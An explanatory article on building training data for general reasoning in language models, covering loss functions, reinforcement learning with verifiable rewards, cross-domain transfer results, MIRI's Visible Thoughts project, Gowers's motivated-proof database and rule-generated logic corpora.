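# Designing training data for general reasoning: annotated examples of good and bad reasoning

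## What a dataset for reasoning is meant to fix

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one small piece at a time. Developers first train it on an enormous collection of documents, mostly from the web, and it gets much of its ability to reason from them. Reasoning here means getting from a question or some evidence to a conclusion that follows. People wrote the documents for other purposes, so careful and careless arguments are mixed together without labels, and writers usually publish their conclusions without showing how they reached them. Training data for reasoning is text that someone has made or annotated to fix these problems. Examples include recordings of people thinking aloud, arguments labeled for soundness, web pages graded by a model, and worked solutions with every step marked. The people who make this data are betting that current training methods would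 produce a better reasoner if the text were better.

### Predicting the next token

Documents reach the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training adjusts the model's parameters, written θ, to lower the average loss over the T tokens of a text:

$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

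The loss at a position depends only on the probability the model gave to the token that came next, not on whether the text is true or its reasoning is valid. The higher that probability, the smaller the loss. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and 4.61 for a probability of 0.01.

Over a whole corpus with distribution p, the expected loss per document equals H(p) + KL(p ‖ p_θ). The entropy H(p) measures how unpredictable the text is, and training cannot change it. The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the model's probabilities p_θ are from the frequencies in the corpus, and it is zero only when the two match. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) likewise describes the optimal base model (a model that has had only this first training) as one that matches its training distribution, but notes that an exact match would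 take prohibitively large amounts of data.

In an invented example, a thousand documents report that coffee drinkers live longer. In 700 of them the next sentence is that coffee prolongs life, and in 300 it is that healthier people may drink more coffee. A model that gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.61. A model that reasons better than the corpus and gives the cautious sentence 0.95 has an expected loss of 2.11, so training pushes it back towards the 70/30 split. The split can vary with context, because each prediction depends on all the text before it, so the model learns both arguments and where each usually occurs. If the cautious sentence appears mostly in medical journals, the model will come to write it after text that looks like a medical journal.

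Tests of trained models fit this picture but cannot settle it, since some problems may just be hard for people and models alike. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) tested both on short causal problems in which changing a single word alters the right answer. Both answered correctly that soup on the stove gets warmer, but did badly on soup on the table, which gets colder. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) also reports human-like fallacies in models. *Synthesizing symbolic models of human and machine reasoning at scale* (2026) found similar error patterns in people and models, but the likeness was incomplete, as classifiers trained to guess whether a person or a model had made a given mistake did better than chance. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, a classifier scored 0.60 on the errors of GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from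 OpenAI, at its high reasoning setting, and 0.74 at its low setting.

Removing the weak arguments from a corpus would not remove all of a model's errors. Kalai and colleagues prove that well-trained base models should still make certain kinds of error even when every training document is correct. Their proof compares generating statements with an easier task, sorting statements into valid ones and errors. A base model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its error rate when it is used as a sorter. When facts follow no pattern, as with birthdays, the model must often sort them wrongly. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text occur only once, the bound predicts that the model will invent dates for at least 20 per cent of birthdays. Methods of reasoning do follow patterns, so there is some reason to hope that better examples of reasoning would help more than correcting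 the birthdays in a corpus.

A low loss is also poor evidence of good reasoning. The forum post *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction* makes its case about models of the GPT-3 generation, but few people considered those models better reasoners than themselves.

### The stages of training

Developers train a model in stages, and one small problem can show what each stage adds. A train leaves at 14:40 and the trip takes 95 minutes. When does it arrive?

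Pretraining is the first and largest stage, in which the model learns to predict the next token of a huge corpus. The corpus includes timetables, school exercises and forum threads in which somebody gets the sum wrong. Mid-training continues with the same loss on a smaller, selected set of documents, such as pages of worked arithmetic. In fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate chosen examples. An example might pair the train question with a reasoning trace, the written steps from question to answer. The trace might be "95 minutes is an hour and 35 minutes, an hour after 14:40 is 15:40, and 35 minutes later it is 16:15."

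In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes its own attempts instead of imitating steps it is given. An automatic check accepts or rejects each answer, and training makes the accepted attempts more likely. Suppose the model tries the train problem 16 times and reaches the right answer, 16:15, in four of them. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average is 0.25. GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), a common version of the method, compares each attempt with that average. Up to a rescaling, each right attempt scores 0.75 and each wrong one scores -0.25, and training adjusts the model's probabilities accordingly. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, ran this for 200 training steps, with 512 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. The reward for a mathematics attempt depended on its final answer, and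 the reward for a program was the fraction of ten tests it passed. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) describes rewards from rules and verifiers as the dominant way to strengthen mathematical and logical reasoning.

The check yields an outcome label, which grades only the final answer. An attempt that converts 95 minutes to an hour and 25 minutes, then makes an addition error that happens to give the correct answer of 16:15, receives the full reward. An attempt whose reasoning is correct except for one slip in the last line receives no reward.

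### What counts as general

General reasoning means drawing sound conclusions in fields and on task types unlike those in the training data. We can test whether a new dataset improves it by training a model on the data and checking whether the model improves on kinds of task that the data did not contain.

Researchers apply the test with varying strictness. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026), on training models to find counterexamples in mathematics, reports "out-of-domain transfer", but the other domain consists of four standard mathematics benchmarks. Cheng and colleagues looked much further afield. They trained two models, Qwen3-14B from Alibaba and Gemma-3-12B from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems and then tested both on a wide range of tasks. Some of their scores, in per cent:

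| Task | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.4 | 35.3 | 30.5 | 30.8 |
| Advanced science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
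| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

After training on the same data, both models improved at mathematics, but in each of planning, science and tool use, one model improved and the other got worse. Even the largest gain, on CoQA, is hard to interpret. CoQA scores an answer by how many words it shares with a short reference answer, so a model could raise its score a lot by learning to answer briefly.

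Cheng and colleagues attribute the pattern to a change in which strategies a model picks. They collected 16 answers from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after the mathematics training, and grouped the answers by method. The mean number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming problem, the model used three methods across its 16 answers before training and binary search every time afterwards. About one in eight of the later answers used a method absent from the earlier samples for that question, so training did more than remove methods.

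Their mathematical account, which rests on idealised assumptions, shows how training can make a model worse at some new tasks. Let M be the strategies that work on a new task, S the strategies that the training problems favoured most, and π₀ the original model's probabilities. After training, the chance of picking a working strategy is π₀(S ∩ M) / π₀(S). Suppose the original model picks strategies A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training favours A and B. The chance of picking the right strategy then rises from 0.5 to 0.625 on a new task that needs A, but falls from 0.2 to zero on one that needs C.

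Other results offer more support for transfer. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) found that scores in general logic and coding stayed level or rose slightly after mathematics training. Its claim that reasoning patterns transferred goes further than that result, since a level score shows only that the model lost nothing. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers separate specialist models for mathematics, code, database queries and general reasoning, each tested on the other three fields. The specialists beat the base model in nine of the twelve pairings. Mathematics was the most useful field to train on, yet training in the other fields left mathematics scores flat or lower. Since a higher score in one domain can come with gains, losses or no change in others, a builder who wants to claim general reasoning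 has to test the other domains too.

### Missing labels and missing thoughts

Two complaints about ordinary text motivate the proposals. The first is that nothing in the text reliably shows which reasoning is good. A model can pick up indirect cues, such as a journal's style or the spelling in a comment, but a fluent bad argument has most of the same cues as a fluent good one. The usual remedy is a reasoning-quality label, a judgement attached to a document, an argument or a step.

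The other complaint is that text leaves out the thinking that produced its conclusions. A textbook may show that n² + n is always even by writing it as n(n + 1), a product of two neighbouring numbers, one of which must be even. Whoever found the proof perhaps tried 2, 6, 12 and 20 first, wondered about odd and even cases, and only then thought of factoring. None of that reaches the page. In symbols, if x is the question, y the conclusion and z the thinking between them, then

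$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\,p(y \mid x, z)$$

and the corpus mostly contains pairs of x and y. The model has to learn the jump from one to the other with few examples of z. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards gets round part of this, since the model writes its own z, but only where a program can check y.

Fixing one of these problems doesn't fix the other. Labeling a textbook proof "sound" would be correct but wouldn't teach a model how to find the proof. A full record of someone's muddled thinking contains plenty of z, the reasoning that leads to an answer, but without a label the model learns to imitate the muddled thinking.

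### "GPT learning from smarter texts?"

On 8 January 2023, about five weeks after the release of ChatGPT, a user named Viliam posted an early, simple version of the labelling idea as a question on LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI (listed on the forum's *GPT* index page). Viliam called it a random idea from someone without a deep understanding of GPT, and asked whether training a model on smarter text would make it smarter. Writing enough new text would take too much work, so Viliam suggested annotating existing text to mark which passages the model should take more or less seriously. The model might read the serious text five times. For sources, Viliam proposed well-reviewed high-school textbooks and upvoted comments from the better parts of Reddit.

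One commenter replied that a model has to learn the stupid text along with the smart, and that this does no harm in itself, since a smart person can impersonate a stupid one. The commenter argued that the problem is that users have no efficient way to tell the model which to be, so it guesses from the look of the prompt. The commenter proposed tagging every training text with its source and publication date. A story that opens in 2034 but was published in 1985 would be tagged 1985, so the model would not mistake it for news from the future. A user could then ask for a textbook on fusion plants under the tags "scientific article" and "2040". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, made a related point in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (8 April 2023), arguing that predicting everything people write is harder than being any one of them.

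Another, less enthusiastic commenter noted that researchers had already trained models on dated text, that web addresses and other clues often reveal a date anyway, and that labelling most of the web by hand would waste expert labour. A third generalized the idea. If a model learns to predict a text from a summary placed before it, users can ask for any property the summary includes. For example, a model trained on chess games that each begin with the winner's name will tend to continue a game so that the player named in the prompt wins. Labelling valid arguments as "valid argument" should likewise let users request valid arguments. A language model could write the summaries.

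The coffee example gives a rough idea of what these suggestions could achieve at best. If the model reads the 300 cautious documents five times, they count as 1,500 against the 700 careless ones, and the share of cautious continuations rises from 30 to 68 per cent. Perfect tags would separate the two groups entirely. But if the tags are right nine times in ten, 270 cautious documents and 70 careless ones end up under "serious", and a request for serious text produces the careless argument about one time in five. Experiments are needed to show whether real models follow this arithmetic.

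Viliam's question left most of the practical choices open, and anyone who builds such a dataset has to make them:

- what to collect: existing documents, records of people at work on a problem, traces that a model writes, or arguments built by rule
- who judges the reasoning, and by what standard
- how the labels enter training, whether as a filter, as extra repetitions, as tags in the text or as rewards
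- at which stage of training to use the data
- how to test success, which includes deciding what kinds of task to keep out of the data altogether

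## Recording how people think while they solve a problem

Dataset builders can ask people to record the thinking that books leave out. Starting in 2021, the nonprofit MIRI tried this with storytellers, and mathematicians have since proposed several ways to do it for proofs. The work is slow because a full account of someone's thinking is much longer than the result, and people quickly forget how they arrived at an idea.

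### Stories with the author's thoughts attached

In November 2021, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI, launched the Visible Thoughts Project, offering prizes for a set of annotated stories. The stories would be "dungeon runs", text games in which a player types an action and a "dungeon master" describes what happens next. Language models could already play the dungeon master with modest success. MIRI wanted people to play the dungeon master and write down, before each piece of story, what they were thinking as they made it up. A model trained on these runs might then write out its own thoughts before continuing a story. MIRI mainly hoped this would make models easier to understand, and saw better storytelling as a possible side effect.

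In MIRI's sample run, a student named Prota hears a shout on the way to breakfast at a magical academy. The author notes that the shout comes from Morven, a fire mage who is about to attack a zombie. Prota's roommate Lior recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie, so Lior will worry that Morven is about to set something on fire. The player sees only the resulting line, in which Lior hopes Morven won't burn down the academy. An ordinary novel would include Lior's remark but not the reasoning about who knows what.

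Authors were to write reasoning about the fictional world in plain text, reasoning about the plot and the player in parentheses, and facts to remember in square brackets. They could also use curly brackets when they noticed that the story had no way forward and they had to back up.

A full run would have about 1,000 steps, each with about 250 words of thoughts, 50 words of story and a short action by the player. MIRI estimated that a skilled author would take two months to write the 300,000 words in a run. It offered $20,000 for each of the first ten runs and $1 million for a further 100, or $20 a step for the first ten and $10 a step for the rest. The time estimate looks optimistic, because an author working 21 days a month would have to write about 7,000 words a day. At 2,000 words a day, a run would take seven months.

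Readers of the announcement raised a more basic worry, that authors might think up the story first and then invent thoughts to justify it. One reader suggested having one person write the thoughts and another continue the story from them. Another suggested hiding the thoughts in a finished run, having a second team make up replacements, and testing whether judges could pick out the originals. The same reader asked whether recording authors thinking aloud would be better, since writers plan a lot in advance, write many scenes with little thought and think hard at a few points, whereas a form requires them to write down about the same amount of thought at every step.

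MIRI's planned experiment addressed part of this. A model would learn to predict the next thought from the story so far, and then to predict the next piece of story from the story and that thought. If an operator edited the thought so that Lior has seen the zombie, Lior's next line should change. That change would show that the model uses the thoughts, but not that the human authors used them to write the story.

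MIRI had tried the project privately in mid-2021 and found it too slow. In January 2022 it accepted the first partial run, 266 steps from a team led by a LessWrong user called Vanilla_cabs, which earned $5,320 at $20 a step. In March 2023 it cut the rate for new runs to $10 a step, and on 31 May 2024 it announced that it had shut the project down, without giving a reason. Researchers at Google had reported in January 2022 that large models did better on some reasoning tasks when a prompt led them to write out intermediate steps. This may have weakened the case for the project, because anyone could now get visible thoughts from a model without paying an author, though they were the model's thoughts and not a person's.

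### Proofs that show where their ideas come from

Timothy Gowers, a Cambridge mathematician who won the Fields Medal in 1998, wants to fill the same gap in mathematics. Cantor's theorem makes a good example, and *Data for Mathematical Copilots* (Frieder, Bayer and colleagues, 2024), which Gowers co-wrote, goes through it in detail. Suppose a function f assigns to each element of a set X some subset of X. The theorem states that f always misses at least one subset. The usual proof names the set

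$$D = \{x \in X : x \notin f(x)\}$$

and checks that f never produces it. If X is {1, 2, 3} and f(1) = {1, 2}, f(2) = {3} and f(3) = {1, 3}, then D is {2}, which is indeed missing from the list. The check is easy, but a student may well wonder how anyone thought of D.

A motivated proof answers that question by treating the missing subset as an unknown, the set of all x with some property P, and working out what P has to be. For every element y, the unknown set must differ from f(y), so some element must belong to exactly one of them. The only element available is y itself, so it is the natural one to try. P(y) should then be false if y is in f(y) and true if it is not. That makes P the property "y is not in f(y)", and the unknown set is D.

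*Motivated Proofs* (Morris, 2019) describes motivated proofs intuitively as ones without "puzzling" steps. Mathematicians also call such a step a rabbit out of a hat. A database needs a stricter test for these steps than whether they surprise a reader. One clear case, given in *What library reasoning is acceptable in a motivated proof?* (Gowers, 2022), is choosing an object that is in no sense present in the current state of the problem. The aim at that point was to find a finite set of moves that could generate every proof people would call motivated.

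On 22 September 2025 Gowers, in *Creating a database of motivated proofs*, invited the public to help build a collection of this kind. He had considered asking mathematicians to send in accounts of how they found their proofs, but saw several problems. People can forget where an idea came from within seconds, and what seems obvious to one person can puzzle another. Contributors would also disagree about what "motivated" means, so the entries would need heavy editing. Finally, an account could describe the person more than the mathematical reasons why somebody could find the proof.

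So contributors would build each proof out of standard moves. At any moment the solver is in a proof-discovery state, a record of the questions asked so far, the results proved, and how they bear on one another. Usually the solver is working on one question, which has some hypotheses and a goal. A move turns this state into a new one. Besides ordinary logical deduction, the moves include:

- calling up a known theorem, if it is an obvious one to think of in the context
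- trying an object that already appears in the state, or an extreme or especially simple one
- leaving an object unspecified, as a "metavariable", and noting which properties it turns out to need
- asking a more general or more special question, for instance by dropping a hypothesis

Contributors would enter the moves through an interface that does not let them type in data. They could select expressions on the screen, click buttons, choose from short menus and accept or reject obvious suggestions. To show that some object exists, they would have to generate it from what is already there instead of pasting in the answer.

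In Gowers's main example, the goal is to find a z with f(z) = 1, where f(x) = exp(p(x)) and p is a polynomial.

1. Exponentials and polynomials are continuous, and f combines the two, so the solver can see almost without thinking that f is continuous.
2. The goal looks like the conclusion of the intermediate value theorem, by which a continuous function takes every value between any two of its values.
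3. The solver therefore calls up the theorem and adds it to the available hypotheses.

To check that the last step was obvious, Gowers asked ChatGPT which results might help him find a z with f(z) = 1, where f is a function from the reals to the reals. Its second suggestion was the intermediate value theorem, although he had not mentioned that f was continuous.

The example stops there, and the goal needs a further condition on p. If p(x) = x² + 1, then f never falls below e and there is no such z. If p(x) = x³ − x + 2, the solver can continue with the other moves. The theorem requires points a and b with f(a) < 1 and f(b) > 1, and the solver leaves both unspecified. Since f(a) < 1 exactly when p(a) is negative, the solver now only needs to consider p. Trying 0, 1 and −1 gives p = 2 each time, so any of them can serve as b, but none can serve as a. Trying −2 gives p = −4, so z lies between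 −2 and 0. A textbook would probably print only the −2 and the 0.

The ChatGPT test is practical, but its standard depends on the model. A stronger model will suggest more theorems, so an idea that would have counted as a rabbit in 2025 may pass as obvious two years later. Gowers expected models to sometimes make far from obvious suggestions that happened to work, and planned to pay moderators to catch them. The prototype also relies on a language model to carry out the moves and does not formally verify the proofs, so users have to catch the mistakes.

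Gowers set a target of around 1,000 entries within two years, which he called quite ambitious. He hoped to have the interface ready by the end of 2025, but it was late. On 31 March 2026, in a Cambridge talk titled *Towards a database of motivated proofs*, Gowers (2026) demonstrated a working prototype built mainly by Anand Tadipatri, a member of his group. The abstract described it as "very preliminary" and lacking many features it would need. By mid-August 2026, with about 13 months left to reach the target, Gowers had not announced on his blog that the platform was open.

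### Workflows, transcripts and datasheets

Finding a proof is only part of a mathematician's work. Frieder and colleagues want data on the rest too, such as searching the literature, testing a conjecture on examples and choosing definitions. They propose breaking this work into workflows, sequences of small tasks that people in a field often do in the same order.

One of their workflows is for bounding how fast the solution of a differential equation can grow. A mathematician finds a quantity E that measures the size of the solution, computes its rate of change, bounds that rate in terms of E, and applies a standard result called Gronwall's lemma. An invented example is u′ = u sin u. If E = u², its rate of change is 2u² sin u, which is at most 2E. The lemma then implies that E can grow no faster than e^{2t}, so u can grow no faster than e^t. The training example would contain the equation,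 the quantity, its derivative, the bound and the final inequality, with connecting text. Software could generate thousands of sets of these mathematical objects, and varying the text would show a model many ways of linking them.

This works less well for long workflows. In low-dimensional topology, which studies shapes of up to four dimensions, some workflows have eight or more stages, most with several choices, and the number of examples needed to cover the combinations can grow exponentially. A finished sequence also leaves out part of the work. In the growth problem, mathematicians typically want to try several guesses for E, but the example includes only the one that worked.

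Frieder and colleagues consider following research projects from start to finish to capture real work, but somebody would have to classify and record each task without getting in the researcher's way. They recommend starting with transcripts of lectures, seminars and panel discussions, many of which are already on video. They also mention a video series in which Gowers narrates his thoughts while solving competition problems. Conversations at conferences would be fresher than lectures, but the participants would have to agree to be recorded.

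Frieder and colleagues tested whether a builder could get motivated proofs by having a model write them or pick them out of existing text. The test was small, using five elementary results and two models of the time, OpenAI's o1-preview and Meta's Llama 3.2-90B. When asked to write motivated proofs, the models often disguised unmotivated steps instead of explaining them. In its proof of Cantor's theorem, for example, o1-preview said that an important question arose, whether x belongs to f(x), without explaining why anyone would ask it.

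The models then judged proofs that the researchers had already classified. Both recognised nearly all the motivated ones. On unmotivated proofs, o1-preview was right in 28 of 30 judgements and Llama in 11 of 30. Llama did worst on a model's failed attempts to write motivated proofs, getting 3 of 15 right, perhaps because these were as long and chatty as real motivated proofs. Llama did better when choosing the motivated proof from a pair, getting 37 of 48 right, compared with 24 expected by chance. Five theorems are too few for firm conclusions, but the results give dataset builders some reason to show a judge two proofs at a time and to include bad examples that look like good ones.

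Frieder and colleagues also drew up a datasheet, a list of questions for anyone who publishes a mathematical dataset. The questions include whether the data covers only finished results or also the steps towards them, whether the proofs are motivated and who confirmed it, who rated the difficulty, and how many people checked the informal mathematics for errors. Filling it in takes little effort, and later users would know whether a collection of a million proofs contains any of the thinking behind them.

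### What the money buys

None of these projects has reported training a model on its data, so for now we can compare only their designs.

| One item | Cost | What it records | Planned size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible Thoughts run | $20,000, later $10,000 | Thoughts that an author wrote down while inventing a story | About 110 runs |
| Structured motivated proof | No published figure; the public contributes and moderators are paid | A route to the proof made of permitted moves | About 1,000 proofs |
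| Generated workflow example | Very little once the software exists | The usual order of steps, with new objects filled in | None set |
| Transcript of talk or live problem-solving | Low if a recording exists | What someone said aloud | None set |

Live problem-solving probably comes closest to real thought, because the speaker does not yet know which ideas will fail. It is also messy and hard to collect in quantity. MIRI's writers recorded their thoughts as they went, but a judge decided whether to pay them, which gave them a reason to tidy up. Gowers's contributors usually know the proof before they start, so an entry may not match how anyone found it.

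A reconstruction of someone's reasoning that follows set rules could be better training data than an accurate record of what they thought. A model that is learning to find proofs needs methods it can reuse, and how a particular person stumbled on an idea may not help with the next problem. This argument is weaker for the parts of thinking that reconstructions tend to leave out, such as the hour spent on an approach before giving it up.

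All the handmade datasets are limited in scale. MIRI's 110 runs would have come to about 33 million words, and a thousand proofs would come to far fewer. Even 33 million words is plenty for fine-tuning but a tiny part of a pretraining corpus. Anyone who needs more would have to let a model write the thoughts, which would make them somewhat less faithful to how people think.

### Did ordinary proofs hold models back?

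Gowers justified his database by predicting what would happen without it. He expected a model trained on tidied-up proofs to pick up their style, so that when a problem was too hard, it would produce an unexplained idea of its own and an argument that the idea works. Wrong ideas of this kind look much like right ones, which makes it hard for statistical training to penalise them. Gowers thought the model would therefore learn to guess and check, making an intelligent guess, testing it, and guessing again if it fails.

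This works when an expert would find the right guess fairly natural. Research problems are, almost by definition, not straightforward for experts. Gowers concluded that current approaches would plateau below research level, though he allowed that models might still spot easy arguments that experts had missed. He hoped that a database of how proofs were discovered would give models something better to imitate.

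The forecast began to look doubtful within eight months. In *A recent experience with ChatGPT 5.5 Pro*, Gowers (2026) describes giving the model open questions about sums of integers. One concerns how many different sums can be made by adding two members of a set of k integers. The mathematician Mel Nathanson had shown how to get every possible count using integers up to 2^k − 1, and asked whether smaller integers would do. In 17 minutes ChatGPT found a construction whose largest integer grows only like k², the best possible rate. For k = 20, Nathanson's limit is over a million, while ChatGPT's is some multiple of 400.

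That answer fits guess and check, since ChatGPT took a known type of construction and used a more efficient standard set in it. Its answer to a harder version of the question fits less well. Isaac Rajagopal, a student at MIT, had proved an exponential bound for sums of more than two members, and ChatGPT improved it to a polynomial one. Although the result relied heavily on Rajagopal's paper, he thought the key idea was, as far as he could tell, completely original, and wrote that he would have been very proud to find it after a week or two of thought. Gowers, who had contributed no mathematics, judged the result to be at the level of a reasonable chapter in a combinatorics PhD.

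In August 2026 OpenAI announced solutions to ten major open problems. One was the first example of a non-sofic group, an algebraic structure that finite systems of permutations cannot approximate. Another concerned parties at which every pair of guests is joined by a thread in one of k colours. With enough guests, some three must be joined by threads of a single colour, and OpenAI showed that the number of guests needed grows faster than any exponential in k. Gowers (2026), in *What sort of maths are LLMs good at?*, called the ten results extraordinarily impressive and said he had not necessarily expected to see the colouring problem solved in his lifetime. His exception for easy arguments that experts had missed can hardly cover a result like that. Models had reached research level within a year of his forecast, before his database had opened for entries.

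His description of how models work has held up better. He wrote that experts were often amazed by a solution at first, but then found on a closer look that its approach was not very new and that a suitable specialist could have found it with a small hint. If that is right, the mistake was to assume that guess and check would soon stop producing solutions. A model that knows most of the literature and can make a huge number of attempts gets much further with it than a person would.

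Reinforcement learning may also have helped, because a model that learns from its own attempts does not depend entirely on imitating tidy proofs. Gowers wrote in 2025 that much of his argument applied to such systems too, for slightly different reasons. In 2026 he pointed out that human mathematicians learn a lot about research by doing it, which is arguably the nearest human equivalent to reinforcement learning. None of this shows that records of thinking are useless. A company may have private ones, and we don't know how the same models would have done with a thousand motivated proofs added to their training.

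By August, Gowers had come to see the difficulty as judging whether an approach is getting anywhere. Mathematicians have what he calls a "nose" for this, and they use it to abandon most approaches early. He suspected that models did not yet have it to the same degree. In his own sessions, GPT-5.6 Pro often reported that it had reduced an open problem to a narrower one. These reports sounded promising at first, but less so after five reductions without obvious progress. He thought the skill might be slow to develop because published proofs contain few examples of fruitful and fruitless directions, and because a fast machine gains little by being selective.

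A model's speed could hide that it is bad at giving up on unpromising moves. Suppose every state offers ten possible moves. The model tries them all, while a mathematician discards all but two, and the model works a million times faster. For a proof of eight moves, the model has about 390,000 times as many paths to search but still finishes first. For a proof of nine moves, it has nearly two million times as many, so the mathematician finishes first. The model's weakness would therefore go unnoticed on proofs shorter than nine moves.

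Gowers thought models might well acquire a nose within a year or two, and warned that the post would soon be of interest mainly as a record of early August 2026. The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs* criticised other coverage for wrongly presenting him as a sceptic. Gowers said he would be convinced by a proof as surprising as the 2016 solution of the cap-set problem, which used polynomials in a way he had never thought of trying. He also suggested changing the reward in training to penalise models for exploring too many dead ends or taking an answer from the literature.

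If this new diagnosis is right, models need examples that Gowers's database might not contain. He planned to collect proofs that contributors had successfully generated, and he has not said whether entries would include the moves that failed. If they don't, a model could learn from the database where good ideas come from but would have few examples of people abandoning bad ones. MIRI's format let authors record such moments in curly brackets but didn't require them to. A click-based interface could record abandoned moves with almost no extra effort, if contributors were willing to let others see them.

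## Generating arguments whose validity is known by rule

A program can write arguments and label them without a human judge if it builds each one from a form known to be valid. An argument is valid when no possible situation makes all its premises true and its conclusion false. Validity depends only on the form of the sentences, so a single valid form can produce thousands of correct arguments on different subjects. Quantity is therefore not the problem it was for handmade records of thinking. It is still uncertain whether a model learns anything from such arguments that it can use elsewhere.

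### An argument and its invalid twin

In an invented example, the program starts from this scheme:

$$\forall x\,(Fx \to Gx),\quad \forall x\,(Gx \to \neg Hx),\quad Fa \;\vdash\; \neg Ha$$

In words, every F is a G, no G is an H, and a is an F, so a is not an H. The program picks a name and three properties from its word lists, adds a premise that the proof doesn't need, and shuffles the premises:

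- No subscriber to the Gazette owns a bicycle.
- Everyone who owns a bicycle lives near the station.
- Marta belongs to the rowing club.
- Everyone in the rowing club subscribes to the Gazette.
- Therefore, Marta does not own a bicycle.

The sentence about the station is a distractor. To make the invalid twin, the program reverses the fourth sentence, so that everyone who subscribes to the Gazette belongs to the rowing club. All the premises could now be true and the conclusion false, if Marta is a member who doesn't subscribe, owns a bicycle and lives near the station. The twin gets the label "unknown", because Marta may still own no bicycle. If the program had instead changed the first sentence to "Every subscriber to the Gazette owns a bicycle", the premises would prove that Marta owns one, and the label would be "disproved".

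The two versions use nearly the same words, so a model can't tell them apart by topic, tone or length. The program has to check the twin, because a distractor can accidentally make it valid. If one of the added sentences were "Nobody in the rowing club owns a bicycle", the conclusion would still follow. A solver can catch this by searching for a situation where the premises hold and the conclusion fails.

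### Teaching GPT-2 from 71 schemes

In *Critical Thinking for Language Models*, Betz, Voigt and Richardson (2020) modelled their corpus on critical-thinking courses, where students learn by doing many good exercises. They chose eight simple argument schemes and varied them with "not", "and" and "or" to get 71. They filled these schemes with sentences about relatives, football fans and shampoo buyers, and used the resulting arguments to train three sizes of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Half of the training text was news stories and books. All the arguments were valid, with no matching invalid versions.

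The models then had to finish the conclusions of new arguments. On schemes left out of its training, the largest model supplied the right final term 85 per cent of the time, up from 21 per cent before training. When it also had to decide whether the conclusion needed a "not", it was right 60 per cent of the time, up from 11 per cent. However, it also gave the exact opposite of the right conclusion in 17 per cent of cases, up from 1.5 per cent.

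Betz and colleagues also wrote an argument unlike any in the corpus: "Every philosopher is mortal. Hermes is not mortal. Therefore, Hermes..." After training on only three schemes, which did not include the one needed here, the largest model wrote "is not a philosopher" in all 100 attempts. The smallest model, with the same training, did so twice and sometimes wrote about football clubs and shampoo instead. A model apparently needs a fair command of language before it can apply a pattern to new material.

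Results on outside benchmarks were mixed. On a set of diagnostic questions about whether one sentence follows from another, accuracy rose by 5 to 17 points, depending on model size. On a similar benchmark, SNLI, the two smaller models gained up to 8 points and the largest got worse. Training had no effect on scores on a test of finding the unstated premise in an informal argument, or on LogiQA, a set of critical-thinking questions from China's civil service examination.

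### Design rules for a logic corpus

Hand-picked schemes are somewhat arbitrary. In *Learning Deductive Reasoning from Synthetic Corpus based on Formal Logic* (2023), Morishita, Morio and colleagues instead built proofs from the axioms of first-order logic, a small set of basic rules from which every other valid rule of that logic can be derived in several steps. They trained T5, a Google language model, on one generated corpus, then gave it 300 examples from a second corpus and tested it on that one. Models trained on the axioms averaged 81.3 per cent across six corpora, compared with 78.5 per cent for models trained on RuleTaker, an older corpus with two rules.

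This advantage disappeared on EntailmentBank, whose proofs people wrote by hand. On its easiest task, the axioms corpus raised accuracy from 36.8 to 39.2 per cent and a RuleTaker corpus raised it to 39.4. One likely reason is that a single step in everyday reasoning takes many small steps to build from axioms. The models scored close to zero on proofs with more than four levels, even when their training included proofs with eight. With about ten rules to choose from at each of eight levels, there are very roughly 100 million possible proof patterns, compared with 256 with only two rules.

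For a second corpus, Morishita, Morio and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Reasoning Capabilities of LLMs via Principled Synthetic Logic Corpus*, set out four design rules:

- Fill the schemes with arbitrary content, drawn from about 100,000 words, so that knowing facts doesn't help.
- Include near misses. If a conclusion needs both F and G, add a distractor that supplies only F.
- Use many rules, about 50 in all, including common shortcuts as well as axioms, in proofs of one to eight steps.
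- Phrase each logical form in many ways.

They trained two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 on 100,000 examples, including the steps of each proof. The larger model, with 70 billion parameters, improved in every group of benchmarks. Average scores, in per cent:

| Benchmarks | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 57.4 | 66.1 |
| Mathematics | 60.0 | 63.3 |
| Programming | 46.2 | 52.4 |
| Whether one sentence follows from another | 73.7 | 76.1 |
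| Common sense, science and reading | 67.7 | 68.5 |

The gains are smaller on tests further from formal reasoning, though the gain in programming is surprisingly large. To test the design rules, Morishita and colleagues removed them one at a time and retrained the smaller model. Its logic score fell most, from 52.2 to 49.9, when they left out the distractors. Using only two deduction rules lowered it to 50.4. Using a small vocabulary or a single phrasing left it at 52.2, but each slightly lowered the average over all benchmarks. The new corpus, which follows all the design rules, was also only slightly better than the 2023 corpus. The larger model averaged 64.4 per cent overall with the new corpus and 64.2 with the old one.

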